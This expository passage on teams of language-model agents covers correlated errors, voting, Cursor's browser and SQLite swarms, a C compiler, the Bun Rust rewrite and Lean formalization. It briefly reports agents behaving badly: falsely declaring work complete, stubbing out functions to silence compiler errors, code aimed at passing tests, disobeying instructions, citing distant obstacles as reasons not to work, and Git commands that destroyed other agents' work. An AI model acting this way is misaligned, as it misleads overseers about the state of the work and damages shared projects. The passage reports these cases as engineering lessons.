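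Different models also share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely ahead of the best single model at 71.8% and far below the roughly 94% Kohli calculated for equally accurate independent voters. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

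Kohli treated the answer most of a hundred people gave as the correct one, and deliberately included many questions on which those people disagreed. Some of the shared errors are therefore answers that many people would also have given.

### The Ringelmann effect

In 1913 the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling on a rope. The more of them pulled, the less each contributed. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar decline in teams of agents. They let the correlation depend on the size of the team, as $r = cN^{-\beta}$, and put this into Kish's formula to get the fraction of the team that counts:

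$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{1}{1+c\,(N-1)\,N^{-\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the correlation does not change with team size, and the effective team size cannot exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team.

The main experiments used up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The tasks were hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, graduate science questions from GPQA Diamond, and word problems with numerical answers. Each agent first answered alone and then revised twice. In a debate, it saw the other agents' answers before revising. In one control it saw only its own previous answer, and in another, a placebo, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

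In debates, the effective team size leveled off at about 1.2 on both sets of multiple-choice questions and at 1.8 on the word problems. In the two controls, thirty agents were equivalent to about six on the word problems, so reading one another's answers had removed most of the team's variety. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies mostly gave the same answer before they had any contact, so debate could reduce the variety only slightly.

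These figures measure how varied the answers are, so a team in which every agent is right also counts as one agent. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, got 87% of the MMLU questions right by itself. Its debating teams of five counted as 1.02 agents, probably in large part because most of the agents were right. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether the agents were right and wrong on the same problems, they found a fixed ceiling in the controls as well.

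Debate didn't make the teams noticeably more accurate than the control in which agents reread their own work. On the word problems, accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 16.4 points with debate and 18.2 with rereading. The gain seems to come from taking a second look at the problem. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens for each effective agent.

In the paper's simple model of how agreement spreads, each time an agent in the minority sees the majority's answer, it adopts that answer with some small probability $\alpha$. An agent that sees $k$ peers in each of $\tau$ rounds has $k\tau$ chances to switch, so the remaining disagreement shrinks by a factor of about $(1-\alpha)^{k\tau}$. Two peers for six rounds should then have the same effect as four peers for three rounds, and in the experiments the two effects were close.

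The most useful result for developers may be that they can predict a large team's effective size from small trials. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated $c$ and $\beta$ from teams of two, three and five, and the law then predicted the effective size of teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5 to 12%, depending on the model. Three to five agents that revised their own work gave nearly all the available benefit on the easier tasks, while the harder tasks took about ten.

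Only a mixture of models raised the ceiling. Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised it from 1.2 to 1.9 on the MMLU questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. These teams still had a ceiling, since $\beta$ stayed near zero. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had lower ceilings than the one with 7 billion on all three tasks.

The decline is much steeper than in human groups. Fitting a constant correlation to the curves gives 0.56 to 0.85 for the debating agents and 0.02 to 0.35 for people in three published studies. This compares the shapes of the curves, not their causes. People may try less hard when others are working alongside them, whereas the agents agree because they are copies of the same model.

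### Mixing different models

It is uncertain how much independence a mixture of models provides, because models from different companies often make similar errors. The 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In one set of test results, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

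*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the best case for mixing models. Qwen3-235B answered each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times, and its most common answer was right for 43.3% of them. A vote among single answers from Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 was right for 70.0%. The error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between answers from models in different families. By Kish's formula, the 32 answers are equivalent to 1.4 independent answers, and the four are equivalent to 1.7.

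The other three models might simply have been better at mathematics than Qwen. Liu therefore also compared panels of equal size and accuracy. Panels of different models still beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or four to five of the 30 problems.

Mixing different models can also make results worse. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tried all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On hard questions, the vote scored on average 10 points below the best member of the trio, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When Chen restricted the pool to six models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points. Liu likewise found that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models are very unequal. So mixing models seems worthwhile if they are about equally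 good, or if nobody knows which is best.

Arithmetic explains why accuracy tends to matter more than difference. If two agents err with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both err on the same claim is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two agents that each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors, $r$, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one of them with an agent that errs 10% of the time, and leaving $r$ at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports the same fall in correlation when models are paired across families. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

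Choosing among answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500, which would limit any vote to 94.8%. Strict grading may account for some of the 17, since Chen's best model scored only 83.6% on a test where Liu's Qwen model scored 95.2% with repeated answers. Multiple-choice questions can hide shared failures, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often pick the right letter by luck. Every multiple-choice question on GPQA Diamond was answered correctly by at least one model, but when Chen asked 79 of them again without the options, all the models failed the same ten.

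### Proposing answers and voting on them

Agents can also exchange arguments before they settle on an answer. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the same question. At each step an agent could propose a new answer or vote for an existing one, and any new answer restarted the voting. The agent whose answer won then read all the other answers and wrote the final version.

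| Test | Best single model | Four models together |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.9% | 87.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 69.6% | 68.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the team did far more work than a model answering once. Its advantage is that it came close to the best single model on both MuSR and IFEval, which was a different model on each, without anyone having to know which one it was.

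The team often rejected a right answer that one of its agents had given. On GPQA Diamond, at least one agent was right in 95.5% of cases, eight percentage points above the team's score, though some of those agents may have guessed. On a question about how many of six stars a telescope could observe, only Claude accounted for the star Canopus being bright enough to overload the detector, and it correctly answered two. The team chose Gemini's more detailed but incorrect answer of three. On another question, about the distance of a quasar, the exchange between agents worked as intended. Claude first calculated 6 gigaparsecs, then redid the calculation after seeing that the other agents disagreed. It got the right answer of 8, and three of the four agents eventually chose it.

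Small changes in what the agents could see affected the vote. Normally they saw neither who had written an answer nor how the others had voted. When they could see the authors' names, GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88% of the time instead of 81%, and ties rose from 14% to 23% of questions. When they could see the votes so far, the answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time instead of 54%. Some agents gave an answer's lead as a reason to vote for it, and a vote cast for that reason adds no evidence that the answer is correct.

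### A million steps without an error

For a long task with many dependent steps, it may be better for agents to vote on each step than on the whole answer. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will make an average of ten errors in a thousand steps, and a single error can ruin everything after it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks and failed with more.

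In this system, each agent makes one move. It gets the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answer the same step independently, and voting continues until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes.

To see how reliable such a vote is, suppose there is one wrong alternative. Any run of votes that the right answer wins has some number $j$ of wrong votes and $j+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{\,j+k}(1-p)^j$. Swap right and wrong throughout, and it becomes a run that the wrong answer wins, with probability $(1-p)^{j+k}p^{\,j}$. The first is always $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. These are therefore the odds in favor of the right answer, which wins with probability

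$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, about one step in a million goes wrong, so the chance of completing a million steps without an error is about 36%. With $k = 4$, about one step in a hundred million goes wrong, and the chance rises to 99%. Each extra vote of lead allows about 99 times as many steps with the same chance of success, so the number of votes needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

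The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with $k = 3$, and got all of the million-odd moves right. The model's usual error rate was far below 1%, so a lead of three was enough. The system also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten of the overlong answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones. Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

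Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that a single-agent system could not reach. That claim holds only if a single agent can't clear its context window between votes. They also acknowledge that a short computer program solves the puzzle. The experiment is impressive as a test of reliability.

The method works only if each step is small enough that the right answer is always the most likely one. Someone must also know beforehand how to divide the task into steps. Here the experimenters supplied both the division and the strategy, so the agents never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The errors must also be largely independent. When GPT-4.1 mini went through the same 10,000 random steps twice, it never failed on the same step both times.

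Voting can fail when errors are not independent, as in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps two rows of $n$ pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave o4-mini the strategy and had it vote on each move in the same way. It failed beyond 11 pieces a side, or 143 moves. The model almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves $(1-p)/p$ is greater than 1, so requiring a larger lead makes the wrong move more likely to win.

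Different models had trouble with different moves, so a mixed team might get past them, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this. They used one model and gave it more context. When the agents disagreed about a move, the system had them plan eight moves ahead, some starting from the previous position, and tallied which choice each plan implied for the disputed move. An agent that looks ahead can notice that a bad move brings it no closer to a solution. With this change, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 pieces a side, which takes 195 moves.

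## Hundreds of agents writing one program

Agents that write a program together can break one another's work because the program's parts depend on one another. The agents that read the merchant's letters did not have this problem because each filled in its own table. Suppose a shop's program has a function that calculates the price of an order. One agent changes it to return the price in cents instead of dollars and updates every place that uses it. Meanwhile, another agent writes an invoice page that expects the function to return dollars. Each change is correct by itself, but when they are combined, the program bills customers a hundred times too much.

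Human programmers have the same problem, and most use Git, a program that keeps the history of a shared collection of files (a repository). Each programmer edits a copy, saves the changes as commits, and merges the copy back. Git can automatically combine changes to different lines. If two people changed the same lines, it reports a merge conflict and someone has to decide what to keep. The mistake with the cents would not cause a conflict, because the agents edited different lines.

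Teams of agents mostly work this way too. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming agent, recommends giving each agent its own worktree, a separate working copy of the files. Otherwise agents can overwrite one another's changes, or test a program while others are changing it. In the system described in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager agent starts all the workers from the same version. If a worker's commit causes a conflict, that worker has to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict.

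Worktrees mostly postpone collisions rather than prevent them. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that two agents can rely on incompatible assumptions long before there is anything to merge, and proposes checking what each agent intends to change before it writes. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) instead puts all the agents in one workspace. The system rejects any edit based on an outdated view of the code, and the agent then reads the new version and tries again. Agents also leave comments in the code about what they are trying to do.

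Assigning different files to different agents doesn't guarantee clean merges either. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 167 merge conflicts, and in 79 of them the two sides had edited no file in common. These conflicts probably arose because the two copies started from different versions. Git compares everything that has changed since their last common version, including older changes by others. The researchers were able to redo 48 of the 79 merges with only each side's own changes, and all 48 succeeded without conflicts.

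### Twenty equal agents

The most detailed public record of a large programming team comes from Cursor, whose engineer Wilson Lin began with a single agent in late 2025. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a web browser and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent lost track of its work, announced success far too early and got stuck on details. With newer models from OpenAI, the harness could build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. But Lin judged that one agent would take far too long to build a complete browser, so Cursor set out to test whether ten times the computation would produce ten times the useful work.

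In the first team, all the agents had equal roles. Each agent chose a task and claimed it in a shared file that listed who was doing what. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, the harness had a lock, and only the agent holding it was supposed to change the file. But agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

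Cursor then removed the lock and let every agent write to the file, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for getting the whole browser to work.

A better list can stop agents from repeating one another's work, though it can't make them choose hard tasks. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested a log inside Git where agents claim tasks. Each agent has a copy, and all the copies end up the same without losing any entries. With the log, the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled.

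### A browser in a week

In Cursor's next team, a planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned the tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. Separating the roles solved many of the coordination problems, but every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change partway through. Cursor then gave the planning to the executor and dropped the judge. The executor now had to plan, assign, review, merge and decide when the work was finished. It started pausing at random, doing the workers' tasks itself and declaring the project complete when it wasn't.

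In the design that Cursor settled on, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. If the goal is too big, the planner starts subplanners for parts of it, and they can start their own. (Planners are orchestrators in the terms used so far.) Each worker does one task in its own copy of the repository and sends its planner a report that includes any doubts and any departures from the instructions. Workers don't communicate with one another. Lin's two accounts differ slightly, since the January one still has a judge at the end of each cycle.

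Cursor also removed an agent called the integrator, which checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Cursor stopped requiring error-free commits as well. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the project, as many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. After the change, small errors appeared at a steady rate, and other agents soon fixed them.

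The team then worked on the browser for about a week without human intervention. Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports a peak of some 2,000 agents, about 300 to a machine. The agents wrote more than a million lines of Rust, a programming language whose compiler catches many mistakes as it turns code into a program a computer can run. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes another Cursor engineer who wouldn't yet give up Chrome for it.

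At first it was unclear whether the browser worked. In a critique titled *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported that the code did not compile and that none of the last hundred commits compiled cleanly. Cursor's tolerance for errors probably explains some of these failures. Lin later concluded that such a team also needs a separate, regularly repaired version for release.

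Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser, and Willison (2026) reports in *4 posts tagged "browser-challenge"* that he got it running on 19 January. Google's home page and his own blog were legible, with obvious glitches. JavaScript didn't work, because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code's maintainability 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. Changes to such code take about four times as long as changes to a system rated 4.

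The critic then used a single agent to build a browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust libraries. It displayed Willison's blog correctly except for a missing image. Willison had expected a project like this to need a large team of agents and millions of lines. The two projects aren't directly comparable, because a skilled programmer steered the single agent, while Cursor's agents worked unattended and attempted more, including a JavaScript engine. Still, the result suggests that a basic browser needs only a small fraction of the code that Cursor's agents wrote.

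### Rebuilding SQLite

By July 2026, Cursor had redesigned the system. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the company tested it on a task that the older team of agents had struggled with. The agents had to write a new version of SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust. They had its 835-page manual but no access to its code, its tests, the program itself or the internet.

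Most of the changes fixed particular failures. Two planners that had no information about each other would build the same thing in different ways in different places. In an older run, the agents produced three separate packages for SQL, the language for querying databases. Cursor now instructs planners to make the design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no two parts of the task settle the same question. In the shop's program, the planner would decide between cents and dollars before assigning the price function and the invoice page.

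Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. Git can't resolve disagreements about design, so agents record their decisions in shared documents, and any code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the references show which code has to change.

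In January Lin wrote that workers could handle merge conflicts themselves. By July Cursor had found that they were bad at it and tended to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves the conflicts. Its role is similar to the integrator's, but it steps in only when two changes conflict, whereas the integrator had to approve every piece of work.

Conflicts piled up in a few very large files. Each agent added only a few lines, and no agent was responsible for keeping the files small. In the older run with Grok 4.5, 1,173 agents edited one file, which had 7,771 conflicts. Workers can now flag a file as too big, and the system then blocks new commits while another agent splits the file.

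Agents were also reluctant to change the core of the program, even when it needed changing. Lin thinks they learned this caution from working on existing programs alongside people. Cursor now allows an agent to break things on purpose if it keeps the change small and explains the reason in a comment. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and agents that hit the errors find the comment and adapt their own parts. In the shop's program, an agent could give amounts in cents their own type, and the invoice page would not compile until someone corrected it. This approach requires a compiler that catches such mismatches, which many programming languages lack.

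Finally, the agents write a guide for one another, which Cursor calls the Field Guide. Its index goes into the context window of every new agent. A model doesn't learn from the jobs it does, so the useful entries describe surprises that would otherwise slow down the next agent too. The guide has a line limit. Such a limit is useful because long instructions can crowd out the task and the code, as OpenAI found when it gave its own programming agents one big file of instructions.

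Cursor also added several kinds of reviewing agents and wrote its own replacement for Git. Lin doesn't report the separate effect of any of these changes, so we can only judge them together.

### The same models in a different organization

Cursor ran the old and new systems with the same models and time limit, in four combinations of planner and worker. It scored the results with a test suite from the SQLite project that contains millions of queries with known answers. The agents didn't know the suite existed, and Cursor's staff checked the code for cheating afterwards.

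| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Queries right after four hours, all four combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Packages of code, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code, Fable 5 planning for Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The new system did better in every combination, and all four of its runs later reached 100%. Cursor stopped the old system's Grok 4.5 run early because its conflicts kept accelerating. With the same model, the new system scored 80% after four hours.

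This is quite close to what people credit Napoleon's corps with, since the models stayed the same and only the organization changed. But Cursor gave the old and new teams the same amount of time, not the same number of tokens, and it seems to have run each combination only once. The old system also dates from the time of GPT-5.2, so its instructions may have suited the newer models badly. With Fable 5 as the planner, the old system eventually passed the whole suite too, though with six and a half times as much code. In that combination, reorganizing the team made the work faster and the program much smaller, but wasn't necessary to pass the suite.

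The old Grok 4.5 team made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new team's pace, and had more than one conflict per commit. If the new team kept up its pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, so a large part of the drop in conflicts comes from making fewer changes. The difference also shows that the number of commits, which Cursor had cited as evidence of its browser team's output, is a poor measure of progress.

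The new runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so the price of the worker model mattered most. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the workers alone cost $9,373. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, the workers cost $411. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, a stronger planner, did not save money. Planning cost slightly less, but the workers used several times as many tokens. That run cost $2,234, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, which gives the figures from Cursor's charts.

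The charts also include two "solo" runs, at $5,153 for Opus 4.8 and $20,057 for Fable 5. These almost certainly used many agents, and "solo" seems to mean that one model was both planner and worker. Lin writes of GPT-5.5 "alone" when it filled both roles, and offers the code from the solo Opus run as an example of the swarm's output. The Decoder also uses "solo" this way for the GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 runs. Cursor graded the solo Opus and Fable runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality.

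The experiment therefore had no single-agent baseline. It is good evidence that one way of organizing a team can be much better than another, but it doesn't show whether a team is better than one agent. Lin argues that a lone agent drifts on long projects because it has to keep both the overall plan and the details in its context window, and suspects that the team gains more from small contexts than from working in parallel. If so, a single agent that cleared its window between tasks, as with the letters, might do nearly as well, only more slowly, but Lin doesn't report trying this.

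### A C compiler without an orchestrator

Equal agents did better at Anthropic. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote a compiler for C, the language in which most of the Linux operating system is written. They had no orchestrator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and whenever its session ended, a new session started with an empty context window. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted one claim and the other agent had to pick another task.

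This resembles the arrangement that failed at Cursor, and it may have worked partly because the model was newer. But Carlini's agents also locked individual tasks rather than the whole list, so they didn't have to wait for one another. They had large test suites for C compilers, and as long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one.

That stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because the kernel counts as one enormous test. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so together they were no more useful than one agent.

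Carlini got around this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the location of the bug. Each agent had a different selection of files, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled both files of a particular pair, and finding these took a further search. A person had found this way to divide the task, and it required a C compiler that already worked.

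After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It could build a working Linux for three families of processors and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. However, it relied on GCC for a small part of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without much success.

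*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), a review by an engineer who has built widely used compilers, compares the compiler to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner found a competent textbook design with nothing new in it, and several choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C programs in general.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project, so a better model clearly helped. We don't know how much the team helped, because Carlini doesn't report giving the job to a single Opus 4.6 agent with the same $20,000.

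### Moving Bun to another language

The agents that rewrote Bun had fewer decisions to make. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in a language called Zig. They kept having to fix memory errors of a kind that Rust's compiler would reject. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had agents translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days, as Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, recounts. (Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran an early version of its Claude Fable 5.)

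Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents made a table showing how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Then, in a trial on three files, one agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. Sumner started the agents on all 1,448 files only after this trial.

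Two minutes later the agents were destroying one another's work. They shared a single copy of the repository, and one agent ran a Git command that sets aside all unsaved changes, including everybody else's. Another agent restored set-aside changes, and a third ran a command that erases them. Sumner couldn't give every agent its own worktree because the repository was so large that the copies would have filled the disk. Instead, Sumner banned all Git commands except those that commit a specific file, along with slow commands such as running the compiler. After that, 64 agents worked at a time, sixteen in each of four worktrees.

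When the agents had finished translating, none of the code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness sorted by package and file and divided among the agents. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. After the compiler errors, the harness handed out the failing tests in the same way. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run.

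The rewrite cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year, with no time for bug fixes or new features, and says Bun would never have accepted that. Sixty-four agents working nonstop for all 11 days would have put in 704 agent-days, so one agent at the same pace might have needed almost two years. A program that people use every day can't go that long without updates. The rewrite probably happened only because a team of agents could do it quickly, even if a single agent could have written the same code eventually.

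The agents had unusually good guidance, though. The Zig version had already settled the design, so they had little to disagree about, and Bun's tests did not depend on the language it was written in. Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. The finished version passed every test on all six platforms, with over a million individual checks on each of the three that Sumner lists. It still introduced 19 known faults, which the developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check contained a step that the program needed. Rust removes such checks from release versions by design, so the step was lost and some web pages under development stopped updating properly. The debugging version kept the step and worked.

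## Teams of agents writing machine-checked proofs

Bun passed all its tests and still had faults, because a test covers only the cases somebody thought to try. A mathematical proof has to cover every case, and a computer can check whether it does if someone first writes the proof in a language made for the purpose, such as Lean. Mathematicians call this formalization. It usually takes far longer than writing a proof for people, because it must include even the obvious steps that a human reader could fill in.

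A Lean file contains the exact statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof by treating the statement as a type and checking that the proof is a value of that type. Rust's compiler does a similar check when it rejects an amount in dollars where the program needs cents.

Lean makes it easy to divide the work. Mathematicians usually prove a large theorem by way of lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it. Lean lets an agent write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so one agent can derive the theorem from three lemmas while others are still proving them. The rest of the proof depends only on what a lemma states, so the way an agent proves it doesn't affect the others' work. The agents don't have to check one another's proofs, because Lean's kernel does. In the earlier formula for imperfect verifiers, the share $f$ of wrong solutions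 that pass is practically zero, so a proof that passes is almost certainly right, however many attempts failed before it.

However, the kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, and a team has to agree on the statements before dividing up the proofs.

### A textbook in a week

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.5 formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics. The work took a week and used 30,000 agents, though not all at once, because each did one small job and then stopped. Some agents translated a chapter's definitions and theorems into Lean without proofs, and others filled in the proofs. Two agents reviewed each change, one comparing it with the book and the other judging the code. Approved changes entered a single queue to be merged into the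 shared version.

The result was 130,000 lines of Lean with about 5,900 declarations (definitions and theorems), including all 340 that the researchers had set as targets. They estimate the cost at $100,000, or about $200 a page, which they think is equal to or less than the salaries of human experts. Without the discount that providers give for text a model has recently read, the cost would have been $430,000.

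Much of this money was wasted. Only about 3,500 runs, or 12%, changed the shared version. Roughly half the tokens went to agents that the researchers dropped when they restarted the system, mostly because of early technical problems. Almost 4,700 runs ended because the task depended on something unfinished, and the system put those tasks back in the queue.

Definitions caused the worst trouble. Agents working on three different chapters each defined the same object, an N-partition, and all three definitions were correct. Another agent then wrote a fourth definition for the chapters to share. Two of the chapters switched to it, but 8,000 lines depended on the third chapter's definition, so the agents kept that one and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

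The agents also wrote two definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for rearranging tables of numbers that takes five pages to explain in the book. Both definitions were wrong, but the kernel couldn't detect this because a definition is neither true nor false. Agents then proved lemmas that happened to hold for the faulty versions. Where a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definition or propose a clear fix.

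Some agents disobeyed instructions and tried to prove theorems that the book only mentions, such as a formula for counting domino tilings. The queue also became a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator had. Agents had to keep updating their changes to remove conflicts, and some gave up and reported a new problem, which made the system start more agents. Strict rules for reporting obstacles produced what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", agents that carefully documented why a distant problem prevented them from working.

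The researchers paused the run a few times and had other agents write a detailed report on what each remaining target still depended on. They recommend recording these dependencies in a graph from the start and using it to decide which agents to launch.

### Finding a lemma that is ready

Prove2Me, a platform where anyone's agents can work on a formalization, has such a graph. Suppose a team wants to prove that no positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ satisfy $a^2 = 2b^2$. One agent sees that this follows from two lemmas. Lemma B allows it to assume that $a$ and $b$ have no common factor. Since $a^2$ is even, Lemma A makes $a$ even, so $a = 2c$ for some $c$. Then $b^2 = 2c^2$, and $b$ is even too, so 2 is a common factor after all. A second agent notices that Lemma A follows from a simpler Lemma C. The graph now looks like this:

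| Statement | Follows from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem: no positive whole $a$, $b$ satisfy $a^2 = 2b^2$ | A and B | waiting |
| A: if $a^2$ is even, $a$ is even | C | waiting |
| B: every fraction can be reduced to lowest terms | nothing further | ready |
| C: the square of an odd number is odd | nothing further | ready |

An agent that asks for work gets B or C. If it takes C, it needs only C's one-line statement in its context window. As soon as the kernel accepts a proof of C, the platform marks A as proved. Once B is proved as well, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

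*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls a proof that relies on other statements in this way a proof-sketch. Nobody can edit a statement once it is posted, so a sketch can't become invalid because a lemma changed. The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one proof means recompiling everything that depends on it, but here an agent compiles only its own proof and the statements it uses.

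A false lemma can still waste a lot of work. Suppose the second agent had written Lemma A more generally, as "if $n$ divides $a^2$, then $n$ divides $a$". This is false for $n = 4$ and $a = 2$. The kernel would never accept a proof, but agents might spend days looking for one, so Prove2Me also accepts disproofs. When agents formalized the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about high-dimensional cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019, one agent's sketch relied on a statement that another agent disproved. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected statement completed that part of the proof.

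The person who starts a project can choose the main lemmas as milestones and approve one Lean version of each, so that agents don't write incompatible ones. The platform also stores a plain-language description of every statement, so agents can search for existing results.

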